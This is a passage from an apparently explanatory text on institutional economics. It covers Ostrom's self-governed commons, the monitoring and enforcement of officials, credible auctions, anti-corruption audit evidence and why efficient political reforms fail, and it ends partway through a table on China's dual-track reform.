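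The government's 2025 deal with the chip maker Intel is a closer comparison. Intel gave the government a 9.9 per cent stake after officials put pressure on the company over grants it was due to receive. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, quotes papers prepared for Intel's board, which was advised to consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration", including help with finding customers. Such help would put rival chip makers at a disadvantage. The stake has made money for taxpayers. Wilkins and Tucker put its value in July at five times what the government paid. But the public has gained hardly any formal say in the company, because the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

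Officials can have private stakes too. Trump holds tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares, according to CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock as he pressed chip giant*. Sanders's bill would bar commissioners from owning AI shares, but not the president who appoints them or the members of Congress who draw up the lists.

Norway largely avoids the conflict by investing abroad, in companies that other governments regulate. The United States can't do the same with AI, because so many of the leading companies are American. It could instead set up a fund that held a small part of every listed company. Such a fund would gain less from weak AI rules, since any harm to other businesses would reduce the value of its other shares. But it would also have too few votes in any AI company to change its behavior.

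## Shared resources governed by their users

Managers run state firms and public funds for their owners, but the users of some pastures, fishing grounds and irrigation canals manage these resources themselves, and some groups have done so for centuries. Economists call these common-pool resources, meaning that it is hard to keep people out, as with a public good, but whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others.

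In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin made a well-known argument that people who share a resource are likely to ruin it. Suppose ten herders share a meadow, and an extra cow is worth 10 to its owner but eats grass worth 15. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, so he adds the cow, and the other nine do the same. Many scholars concluded that a private owner or the state had to take over such resources.

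Users can govern a shared resource themselves, as the cases in *Governing the commons* (Ostrom, 1990) show. About four-fifths of Switzerland's alpine land is common property, and researchers rarely report overgrazing there. In Japan, villages managed about 12 million hectares of forest and mountain meadow in common between 1600 and 1867. Ostrom chose these cases because they had lasted, so they don't show that users usually succeed.

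### The canals of Valencia

Farmers around the Spanish city of Valencia share the river Turia through a network of canals. In 1435, a group of 84 farmers met in a monastery to approve written rules for two of the canals, and many of the customs were already old.

The right to water is tied to the land. Fields that farmers irrigated before the Christian conquest of 1238 get water in proportion to their size, and other fields get none or only the surplus in wet years. When water is short, as it usually is, farmers take turns in a fixed order from the top of the canal to the bottom. A farmer may take as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he doesn't open his gate in time, he must wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops that need water most get it first.

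The farmer next in line waits near his gate, where he can see whether the farmer before him takes too long. Guards also patrol the canals. They work for a syndic, an official whom the farmers elect and who must farm land on the same canal. On Thursday mornings the syndics of seven canals hold a court outside the cathedral. There are no lawyers, and anyone can watch. The court decides each case at once, and the syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision.

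Books of fines survive from nearby Castellón, which had similar rules. They record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 irrigators each had 25 chances a year to steal water. The books record about 200 thefts a year, or 0.8 per cent of those chances. Even if three thefts in four went unnoticed, the rate would be only 3.2 per cent.

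Most fines were a few pennies, although the rules allowed much more. The amount varied with the offence and probably with the farmer's means. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year did not appear in the book again. Japanese villages had written scales of penalties. A patrolman who caught an occasional offender on closed land might just demand some sake for himself. Offenders also lost what they had gathered, and had to pay the village to get their tools and horses back. The worst offenders faced banishment.

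### Why a farmer bothers to watch

Watching for theft takes time and protects everyone's water, so self-interested farmers might leave it to others. A simple game shows when they would do it themselves. Two neighbours share a canal, and at every rotation each gets 10 if neither steals. Stealing gives the thief 4 more and the neighbour 6 less, so if both steal, each gets 8. Watching lowers the watcher's payoff by 1. Each neighbour can see whether the other is watching, and a watcher always catches a thief. The thief is then supposed to give back the 4 and pay a fine of 1. If he refuses, both neighbours steal from then on.

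1. If she doesn't watch, he steals, and she loses 6 to save 1. She therefore watches, and so does he.
2. Under watch, stealing would leave the thief 1 worse off, so both keep to their turns. Each gets 10 − 1 = 9.
3. A thief who refused to pay would save 5 now but get 8 instead of 9 in every later rotation. He therefore pays if he expects more than five further rotations with the same neighbour.

Farmers who expect to leave their land to their children easily meet that condition. But watching must also be easy. If it lowered a farmer's payoff by more than 2, the neighbours would be better off letting each other steal. Valencia's fixed order makes watching easy because the next farmer has to wait by his gate anyway.

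Who suffers from a theft also matters. If the loss of 6 fell equally on twelve farmers, each would lose only 0.5, and nobody would give up 1 to prevent it. The fixed order puts the person with the most to lose next to the potential thief. Castellón also gave the accuser a third of the fine.

Ostrom pointed out that watching others has another private benefit. Many users will obey the rules as long as most others do, and by watching they learn whether most do. They are also more forgiving than the players in many theoretical models, who stop cooperating for good after a single breach. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one Japanese village broke the forest rules. Inspectors kept quiet because they thought the hardship was temporary. The villagers tried to limit the damage, and the forest survived.

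### Testing the design principles

Ostrom found no specific rule that all the successful groups shared, so she looked for more general features and arrived at eight "design principles". Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 later studies. They split three of the principles in two, then coded 77 cases for success and for the presence of each principle. The totals differ between principles because many of the studies did not cover every one.

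| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Someone monitors use | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
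| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Government accepts the users' right to organize | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Local groups belong to larger organizations | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |
| Penalties start low and rise | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |

Every condition is correlated with success, most strongly the presence of monitors who answer to the users. But causation can run the other way. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian forests in which those with guards were in worse shape, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. Researchers may also look harder for good rules in places they already know have succeeded.

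Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, reports on 229 irrigation systems in Nepal. After allowing for differences in the environment, farmer-run systems tended to grow more rice, deliver water more fairly and stay in better repair than government-run ones.

A system can last without being efficient or fair. In a federation of nine irrigation groups in the Philippines, the groups downstream could have grown more with more water, without any loss to those upstream. Members kept shares that roughly matched the labour and materials each group contributed, and renegotiating them could have caused trouble. When users govern a resource, the larger users can also end up governing the rest. In Alicante, another Spanish irrigation system, farmers needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the assembly, but 63 per cent of farms were smaller than one hectare.

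### Talk and penalties in the laboratory

Successful groups usually both talk and punish, so the effects of the two are hard to separate in field studies. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested them separately and together in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. Eight players each divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. In the main version, a token returned 5 in the safe investment and 23 − X/4 in the shared resource, where X was the total number of tokens all players put in the shared resource.

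The group does best when players put a total of 36 tokens into the resource, and each token then returns 14. But a selfish player ignores how much his extra tokens lower the others' returns. In the Nash equilibrium each player puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and each token returns only 7. The group then gets about 40 per cent of the maximum possible gain over the safe investment.

When players could neither talk nor punish, they overused the resource even more than this and got 21 per cent. Talking face to face between rounds raised the figure to 73 per cent, although nobody could enforce a promise and players saw only the group's total. Groups that could not talk but could pay to fine one another got 37 per cent before fees and fines, and 9 per cent after. Groups that talked once and chose to set up their own system of fines did best, with 90 per cent after all costs. Those groups may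 have been more cooperative to begin with, since other groups turned fines down.

Talk also helped more than penalties in a later experiment with a computerized environment, according to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010). Janssen, Lee and Tyson note that both have had effects in various laboratory settings. Purely selfish players would ignore unenforceable promises and would never pay to punish a stranger they meet only once.

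People other than students also behave this way. Ostrom describes an experiment with people who fished a Brazilian lake. Those who gave more to a common fund also used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape. In Colombia, researchers told people in five villages that a new rule limited how long they could spend gathering wood in an experimental forest, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection and a penalty for breaking the rule. These villagers took more wood than people in five other villages, who had no such rule but could talk to each other. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of not being able to talk.

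### When a fine replaces good will

In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70 at the time) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

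| Average late pick-ups per centre each week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

One explanation is that parents had seen the teachers' extra time as a favour they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Suppose guilt had discouraged lateness as much as a charge of 30 shekels would. If any fine removed that guilt, a fine of 10 shekels would increase lateness, and only a fine above 30 would reduce it.

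But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that would hold even if parents were entirely selfish. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have feared that the centre would expel their child. The fine would have shown them that the manager was lenient, and they would still have known this after the fine was removed. The data cannot show which explanation is right. In later online surveys, people who read about a day-care fine said it would make them less likely to be late, though they might act differently in practice.

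In 2012 Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments on incentives and the wish to help others. Incentives often weakened that wish, and less often strengthened it. A fine can signal distrust, make a duty look like a purchase or leave people feeling controlled, and over time it can change what they value. Their examples of success include Ireland's 2002 tax on plastic shopping bags, which followed a publicity campaign about litter. Use of the bags fell by more than 90 per cent. By contrast, the Haifa notice gave no reason for the fine except that some parents had been late.

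### Rules for knaves

The philosopher David Hume wrote in the 1740s that when designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave", though he didn't think everyone was one. The argument for this maxim is that a few knaves can do great damage, because many people cooperate only while most of their neighbours do. Suppose one farmer obeys the rules as long as fewer than five others steal, the next as long as fewer than six do, and so on. Five committed thieves can then start a chain that ends with everyone stealing.

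Bowles argued in *The Moral Economy* (2016) that rules designed for selfish people can make more people selfish. In December 2001 Boston's fire department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year, and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. The next year, firefighters' sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431. The firefighters may have been retaliating against their managers more than losing their sense of duty, but a designer who assumed their motives were fixed would have expected sick days to fall.

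This challenges a premise of the case against new institutions, that new rules do not give anyone new motives. It also challenges mechanism design, which takes people's motives as given. If a rule changes those motives, the designer may predict its effects wrongly, and a replacement institution may work better or worse than expected.

Penalties that start low and rise with repeated offences resolve part of the conflict between Hume and Bowles. A farmer who steals once to save a crop pays a few pennies and keeps his neighbours' good will, while a persistent thief faces a much larger penalty. However, the people who set the penalty need to know which kind of offender they have caught.

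### Beyond the village

That knowledge is among the first things a group loses as it grows. Strangers cannot easily judge each other's excuses, a bad reputation is easier to escape, and a theft harms each of the others too little to make watching worthwhile. Talking helps less when most people cannot take part. A theorem also shows that large groups whose members have independent private values cannot fund public goods efficiently by consent.

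Ostrom's answer was to build large organizations out of small ones. Each Valencian canal runs its own affairs, and the syndics of all seven meet after the Thursday court to decide when to adopt rules for low water. Farmers still watch their neighbours, but they must also rely on delegates, who are harder to watch. Larger systems also tend to depend more on the state. Water producers who shared the groundwater under Los Angeles formed associations, but they also needed lawsuits, negotiated water rights and new public districts.

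The evidence for belonging to a larger organization is weaker than the evidence for local monitoring. In the review by Cox and colleagues, it had the weakest association with success, and the difference could be due to chance. They did not analyse systems too large for a community to run, and they doubted that communities could solve large environmental problems alone.

Outside markets can also weaken local cooperation. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 48 irrigation systems in India, which found less cooperation where farmers had closer links to towns and markets. A farmer who can earn a living elsewhere has less to lose if the canal fails.

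Research on how forest size affects outcomes is mixed. Ostrom cites a study of 152 forests in which small and medium-sized ones were more likely to recover, particularly where the timber had little commercial value and local enforcement was strong. In later work by the same researchers, larger forests did better at storing carbon and supporting local people, especially where communities had more freedom to make their own rules. But a large forest can have few users, so these findings do not show that millions of strangers could govern a resource the same way.

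## Who makes the rule-keepers obey

Farmers who share a small canal can catch water thieves themselves, but a larger institution needs officials to count reports, collect payments and punish cheats. Officials do much of this work out of sight, and they have interests of their own. So rules that give every participant a reason to be honest can still fail because of the officials who run them.

### The legal game and the true game

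Hurwicz distinguished between the legal game, which contains only the moves that the rules permit, and the true game, which also contains every illegal move that people could make, with its real consequences. Myerson points out that either player in a chess game could reach over and grab the other's king. Players don't do this because it would ruin their reputations, which matter outside the chess game.

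Some economists call a Nash equilibrium self-enforcing because nobody gains by changing only their own move. Hurwicz disagreed, because the definition compares legal moves only with other legal moves. In the streetlight example, honest reporting was Ana's dominant strategy, and she had a net gain of 15 after paying 15. In the true game, she can also bribe the clerk who counts the reports with 5. If the clerk changes Ben's report from +5 to +21, Ben and Chloe together seem to favour the streetlight by 1. Ana is then no longer decisive, so she owes nothing, and her net gain rises to 25.

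The bribe makes her 10 better off. If an inspector would discover it one time in four, a fine of more than 40 would deter her. But the town then depends on the inspector, and Ana could bribe him too.

### The chain of guards

Hurwicz took the title of his lecture from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to guard wives because nobody could trust the guards. If each guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. Hurwicz thought this too pessimistic, since people do enforce many rules fairly well, and he described several ways the chain can end.

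- **Physical devices.** Some car parks have spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Some tribes in what is now Washington state punished offenders by leaving them on an island too far out to swim from. Neither needs a guard on duty, although someone has to install the spikes.
- **Honest officials.** Some judges and leaders sincerely want to uphold the rules and have the power or standing to correct others. Hurwicz called them "intervenors" and thought they were rare but real.
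- **Voters.** If the police are corrupt and their elected supervisors ignore it, citizens can vote the supervisors out. The citizens are guards at the top of the chain, and the police are supposed to guard them at the bottom.
- **Guards in a circle.** One guard protects the treasure, a second keeps an eye on the first, and a third on the second. The first guard also checks on the third, so nobody goes unwatched.

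Ambition can also motivate officials to enforce the rules. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed some of it further up. Senior judicial officials broke this up with a sting operation. The arrests advanced their careers, so they did not have to be unusually honest to act.

Each remedy has a weakness. Voters can punish only what they find out about, and Malaysia's voters took nine years to remove the prime minister who had set up 1MDB. The three guards in the circle can agree to split the treasure. Myerson adds that the third guard cannot judge whether the second is watching properly without knowing what the first has been doing. Everyone in the circle therefore has to know a lot about everyone else, which is easier in a group small enough to meet and gossip.

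### When obeying depends on others obeying

Hurwicz considered a test of enforcement under which each person must have a legal move that beats any illegal one, whatever the others do. He recognized that this test was too strict, because even a law-abiding person may see little point in obeying when everyone else is breaking the law. Myerson proposed a weaker test, under which rules are enforceable if, whenever everyone else makes legal moves, each person's best move is also legal.

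Suppose ten officials can each enforce either of two constitutions. If nine enforce the same one, the tenth gains 10 by joining them and loses 20 as a traitor by enforcing the other. Both constitutions pass Myerson's test, but neither passes the strict test, because an official loses by enforcing either one when the other nine enforce the alternative.

Many different constitutions can therefore hold in the same country, with the same people and resources. Myerson saw this as a merit of the theory. Anyone can write a new constitution, but a shared expectation, which comes from culture and tradition, makes it treason to act on it. The test still rules out many constitutions. For example, if one official could take a bribe of 50 unnoticed, the rules would fail even if the other nine were honest.

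### The price of an honest official

The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler worked out in 1974 how much it takes to keep such an official honest. Let G be what the official could gain from abusing the job, p the chance of getting caught, and R the reward the official would then lose, such as a pension or pay above what other jobs offer. An honest official gets R. A dishonest one gets G and keeps R with probability 1 − p. Honesty pays if

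R ≥ G/p.

If an official could gain 100,000 by cheating and has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the reward he would lose if caught must be at least 1,000,000 to deter him. Better auditing that raised the chance to 50 per cent would cut this to 200,000.

The timing of the reward matters too. If an official gets 50,000 a year in extra pay for twenty years, she has 1,000,000 to lose at the start but only 50,000 in her last year, when stealing 100,000 becomes tempting. Paying the extra money as a pension that she forfeits if caught keeps the whole sum at stake until she retires.

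This reward is a rent, like the one Myerson's socialist state had to leave its managers. The state can recover the cost by charging for the job. A new official pays a bond of 1,000,000 and gets it back on retirement if nobody has found any wrongdoing. Few people could afford this, but Myerson was more concerned about the employer's incentives. The employer can falsely convict an honest official, keep the bond, and sell the job again.

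Officials who expect to be falsely convicted have less reason to be honest. If they think there is a 50 per cent chance of losing the reward however well they behave, the reward must double from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000 to have the same effect. That also doubles what the employer gains from a false conviction.

### Judgment before peers

Myerson modeled this problem with a ruler and his provincial governors. The ruler can't see whether a governor is corrupt, but he can see crises, which are more frequent under corrupt governors. A governor's "credit" is the value today of all the rewards the ruler has promised her. Suppose the figures are as follows.

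1. Corruption would bring a governor 40,000 a year and cause an extra 0.4 crises a year. To deter it, each crisis must cost her 100,000 of credit.
2. She could gain 300,000 by rebelling. Her credit must stay at or above this even after a crisis, so it must always be at least 400,000 beforehand.
3. A governor with a credit of 440,000 has a crisis. The ruler can't just cut her credit to 340,000, because another crisis would then push it low enough for her to rebel.
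4. He instead calls her to court, where she cannot rebel, and holds a trial with a random element. With a probability of 85 per cent he reinstates her with a credit of 400,000. Otherwise he dismisses her with nothing. Her credit after the trial averages 340,000, so the penalty is 100,000, as it should be.

If the ruler dismisses her, he must also promise her successor a credit of 400,000, but the successor pays him, say, 50,000 for the post. So he gains 50,000 if the trial goes against her, and nobody could tell from the verdict alone whether he had cheated.

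Myerson's solution is to hold the trial in front of the other governors. The ruler owes them large rewards too, and if they see him cheat one of them, they will stop believing his promises and start stealing or rebelling. The ruler therefore has a selfish reason to judge fairly. Myerson suggests that this is why rulers throughout history have kept courts and councils where high officials could see how the ruler treated each of them.

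The arrangement that protects officials from their leader doesn't necessarily protect the public from those officials, because a close-knit group whose members trust each other can run a corrupt government as well as an honest one. Myerson concluded that the institutions of a new society would need leaders with loyal supporters, and that those supporters would expect privileges. He counted the Founding Fathers themselves as an essential part of the American constitution, because they expected to hold high office under it and so had good reason to defend it.

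### A ruler who runs the mechanism

Most work in mechanism design assumes that whoever operates the rules is well-meaning and keeps every promise. In *Markets Versus Governments*, Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2006) instead put a self-interested ruler in charge of taxes and benefits. The ruler needs to know how productive people are to support those who are doing badly, but he can also use this information to take more from the productive, or keep the revenue for himself.

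Even a benevolent government can fail if it cannot commit to its future policies. Kevin Roberts showed in 1984 that people who reveal that they are productive can expect the government to demand more of them every year afterwards. His model runs for a fixed number of years. If that number is large and people care about the future almost as much as the present, everyone claims to be one of the least productive and does as little work as possible.

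In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, there is no final year, so citizens can always punish the ruler later. They let him keep an agreed share of output and stop working if he takes more, so he does best to keep to the agreement. Citizens can report honestly because he will not use what they tell him against them. This works however impatient the ruler is, although a more impatient ruler must get a larger share.

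The citizens' threat to stop working is hard to believe, because carrying it out would ruin them too. A later model, in *Political Economy of Mechanisms* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2008), uses elections instead. Citizens replace a politician who takes too much with an identical one, and lose nothing by doing so.

To find the pay that keeps a politician honest, suppose the economy produces 100 a year and he can seize a fraction η of one year's output before losing office. Assume that each extra dollar matters equally to him, and that a payment next year is worth δ times as much to him as the same payment now. Being paid x every year is then worth x + δx + δ²x + … = x/(1 − δ) to him today. He stays honest if this is at least 100η, so x must be at least 100η(1 − δ).

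| Value today of 1 next year (δ) | Yearly rent if he can seize everything | Yearly rent if he can seize a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 10 |

The rent that keeps the politician from stealing rises with output, because a larger economy has more to steal. With a rent of 5 per cent, part of what people gain by working harder goes to the politician. The best arrangement for citizens therefore holds output down somewhat, as a tax on work would.

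This distortion fades over time if politicians are at least as patient as citizens. The citizens can then promise to pay the politician later, and a payment due in ten years discourages theft in all the years before it. Eventually he has so much to lose that he wouldn't steal even if output were higher, and the citizens can stop holding output down. If politicians are less patient than citizens, delaying payment is too expensive and the distortion never disappears. It also persists if voters always pay politicians the same amount, however long they have served.

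These results describe the best case, because the citizens in the model all see what the politician takes and agree about when to remove him. Voters who disagree about other things may keep a thief in office because they dislike his opponent more.

Markets can do better than a government when the rent exceeds the value of the government's help. Suppose that each year, bad luck that everyone can see leaves half the people with 50 while the rest get 150, and that everyone values this gamble the same as a steady 93. A government can share output equally, giving everyone 100 minus the rent, so it beats a market without insurance if the rent is below 7. The rent is that low in three of the table's six cases. A private insurer with the same information and powers would be just as tempted, so it would need a rent too.

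Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2008), in *Markets versus governments*, found that stronger checks on politicians and more patient politicians each make government more attractive relative to markets. Government may be the better choice only when people's dislike of risk is moderate. If they hardly mind risk, the insurance isn't worth the rent politicians take. If they mind it a great deal, markets can be better because people can form mutual insurance groups whose members keep their promises for fear of expulsion. The comparison leaves out the separation of powers, which might reduce the rent by having one branch of government check another.

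### Auctioneers who can't cheat unnoticed

A narrower approach is to choose rules that the organizer has no reason to break. A second-price auction doesn't meet this standard, because the organizer can gain by lying about the second-highest bid. A bidder who wins with an offer of $100 may hear that the next bid was $99, and he can't tell whether this is true. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. The VCG rule has the same flaw. An organizer who kept the payments could tell Ana that the streetlight would cost her neighbours 29 instead of 15, and she would still pay.

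Akbarpour and Li call a mechanism credible if the organizer cannot profit from any deviation that every participant could explain innocently. They studied auctions that earn the seller as much as possible and in which only the winner pays. Such an auction can have any two of the following properties, but not all three:

- it takes a single round of sealed bids;
- honest bidding is a dominant strategy;
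- it is credible.

The second-price auction takes a single round of sealed bids and gives bidders no reason to bid anything other than their true values, but the auctioneer can profit by cheating undetected. An auction in which the winner pays their own bid also needs only one round, and the winner would notice if the auctioneer charged any other price, but bidders have reason to bid less than their values. The rising-price auction encourages truthful bidding and prevents the auctioneer from profiting by undetected cheating, but it can't be run as a single round of sealed bids.

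To see why the rising-price auction is credible, suppose each of two bidders has a value equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the price starts at 50. One bidder drops out at 60. The auctioneer can sell to the other for 60, or invent a rival and push the price to 70. The remaining bidder's value is between 60 and 100, so he stays in until 70 only three times in four. Inventing a rival would therefore bring in 52.5 on average, less than the 60 from selling immediately. In the second-price auction, the auctioneer could see his bid before inventing a rival, so she would take no risk.

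Even when winners pay their own bids, a seller can sometimes cheat. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) considers a seller who contacts bidders privately and whose costs the bidders don't know. In its example, scaled up here, two bidders each value an object at either $100 or $200. The seller tells the first that the minimum price is $100 and gets a bid of $167. She then pretends to the second that her costs are high and the minimum is $200. Half the time he pays it, and otherwise she sells to the first bidder, so she averages about $183. Bidders who expect this trick bid less, which leaves the seller worse off. She can avoid the problem by announcing the minimum publicly or by using a rising-price auction.

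Cryptography makes more combinations of auction properties possible. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) uses a digital version of a locked box.

1. Each bidder sends a code that fixes their bid without revealing it, and the auctioneer forwards all the codes to everyone.
2. Bidders then reveal their bids, and anyone can check them against the codes.
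3. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, or the seller's minimum price if that is higher.

The auctioneer can still pose as extra bidders. If the real bids are 5 and 10, she can submit fake bids of every whole number from 1 to 20, reveal those up to 9 and keep the rest locked. The winner then pays 9 instead of 5. The remedy is to fine anyone who leaves a bid locked and give the money to the winner. A fine of 1 for each of the eleven locked bids would cost her 11, more than the 4 she gained.

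Ferreira and Weinberg proved that a large enough fine works if very high values are sufficiently rare. If such values are more common, there may be no fine large enough. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) makes the method work in more cases by having bidders publish their codes without going through the auctioneer. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) extends the method to some auctions of several items, using a public ledger and deposits that bidders forfeit if they don't reveal their bids.

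Another option is to make sure the organizer earns nothing from the payments. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026), a study of markets for shared computing and network capacity, found that this separation can restore credibility, but that even a small ownership stake brings back the motive to cheat. Separation also doesn't stop a supplier who receives a share of the payments from raising prices by understating its capacity, much as owners of several television stations did. In the paper's simulations, fake bidders raised the operator's revenue by 0.9 to 2.2 per cent of the total value the market created, without making the allocation less efficient.

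An organizer may also have good reason to keep the rules secret. The poet Goethe wanted to learn what a publisher would pay for one of his poems, so he left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) shows how to keep rules secret without trusting an intermediary like the lawyer. The method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove that a statement is true without revealing why. The organizer publishes a code that fixes the rules, proves that the hidden rules reward honesty, and later proves that the outcome followed from them.

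A government with a secret poverty score could use a similar method to prove that it had applied the same formula to every family. But the proof would cover only the calculation. In Colombia, officials cheated by changing the recorded answers, which the software then scored correctly.

### Evidence on audits and pay

Somebody therefore has to check the records against what actually happened. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested two ways of doing this in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Engineers independently estimated what each road had cost, and Olken measured missing spending as the gap between this estimate and what the village claimed to have spent. In some villages, the government announced in advance that it would audit the project, which raised the chance of an audit from 4 per cent to 100 per cent. This cut missing spending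 by about 8 percentage points, more than enough to justify the cost of the audits.

Much of the theft continued, though. Even a guaranteed audit may not lead to punishment, because the auditor may be unable to tell how much gravel is in a finished road, or may find only faulty paperwork. In the Becker–Stigler formula, p is the chance that a thief loses the reward, and this can be far lower than the chance of an audit.

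The other approach, encouraging villagers to take part in monitoring, had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages but not missing materials. One likely reason is that a worker who doesn't get his wages loses his own money, while stolen gravel costs each villager very little. Like the worker, the farmer next in line for water had a personal reason to watch.

Brazil has used public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan estimated in 2018 that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent, mainly because mayors became more afraid of legal action. Ferraz and Finan had earlier found evidence for Hurwicz's faith in voters. When an audit published before an election revealed corruption, the mayor was less likely to be re-elected, particularly where local radio could spread the news.

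Higher salaries seem to do little unless someone is checking. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky studied a crackdown in Buenos Aires in 1996–97, when the city began comparing what its hospitals paid for basic supplies. Prices fell by about 15 per cent at first. Better pay for the officials who bought the supplies made no difference while the checks were most intense, but was associated with lower prices once they became moderate. This fits the formula, because even a little extra pay is enough to keep officials honest when they are very likely to get caught.

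Ghana's government doubled police salaries in 2010, partly to reduce bribery. Jeremy Foltz and Kweku Opoku-Agyemang compared the police with other officials who stopped trucks on the same roads, and found that the police demanded larger bribes after the raise. If officers face almost no risk of losing their jobs, the formula explains why the raise failed to deter them, but not why bribes went up.

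Auditors also need the right incentives. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and these firms often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the assigned auditors earned more for accurate reports. The assigned auditors were much less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

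## Who can change the rules, and how a new system gets adopted

Audits and pensions can make officials follow existing rules, but they don't stop a legislature from rewriting those rules. They also don't help a country replace bad rules when the people in power benefit from them.

### A promise nobody can enforce

Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain easily and enforce their agreements, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the legal rights. If politics worked the same way, countries would always adopt efficient rules, because the people who gained from a better system could pay the losers to accept it. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Daron Acemoglu explained that such deals fail because there is no authority above the government to enforce them on whoever holds power next, as a court would enforce a contract between two firms.

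Suppose landowners govern a country, and a reform that opens it to industry would raise total income from 100 to 150 a year. It would also move people to the cities, where they would organize and take power.

| Yearly income | Landowners | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| No reform | 60 | 40 |
| Reform without compensation | 30 | 120 |
| Reform with a payment of 40 to the landowners | 70 | 80 |

1. The landowners would lose 30 a year from the reform alone, so the workers promise them 40 a year.
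2. If the workers keep the promise, both groups are better off.
3. Once the workers govern, the payment costs them 40 a year and the landowners can no longer make them pay it.
4. The landowners foresee this and block the reform, and the country goes without an extra 50 a year.

The workers can't solve the problem by paying in advance. If 1 next year is worth 0.95 today, a yearly loss of 30 is worth 600 today, which is fifteen years of the workers' present income. A lender who advanced the money would have to trust the future government to repay it. If the landowners kept power instead, the workers would have to put their savings into workshops, and they would need a promise that the landowners wouldn't later tax those workshops away.

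Rulers may also keep bad policies because they sincerely believe in them, but Acemoglu's argument explains why bad policies can survive even when everyone knows they are bad. Sebastian Galiani, Gustavo Torrens and Maria Lucia Yanguas tested his argument with a laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem*. They found that players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when doing so meant giving up some power.

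In *How Reform Happens*, Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer (2026) found that richer countries attempt more reforms and succeed more often. They suggest this may be because richer countries are better at compensating people who lose from reform.

### Keeping the old quotas

China's "dual-track" reform, which began around 1980, compensated people who stood to lose from it without requiring them to trust a new government. Farms and factories still had to deliver fixed quantities at the old planned prices, but could sell anything beyond that at market prices.

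Suppose a mine must deliver 100 tonnes of coal to a power station at a price of 10, and the market price would be 20. If the government freed all prices at once, the power station would pay 1,000 more, so it would fight the reform. With two tracks, it still gets its 100 tonnes at 10. If the mine can dig an extra tonne for 15, it gains 5 by selling it to someone else for 20. The quota works like a fixed payment of 1,000 from the mine to the power station, and doesn't affect whether the mine digs one more tonne. If the power station may resell its coal, it also has reason to save a tonne whenever doing so costs less than 20.

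The old plan already recorded who received what, so the government didn't have to ask people how much they stood to lose, and nobody could exaggerate their losses to get more compensation.

*How Reform Worked in China* (Qian 2002) has a table showing how the economy grew outside the plan. Permanent state jobs count as part of the plan, and all other jobs count as outside it.

| | Under the plan | Outside the plan |
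|---|---|---|
| Grain, 1978 to 1988 (million tonnes) | 47.8 to 50.5 | 257 to 344 |
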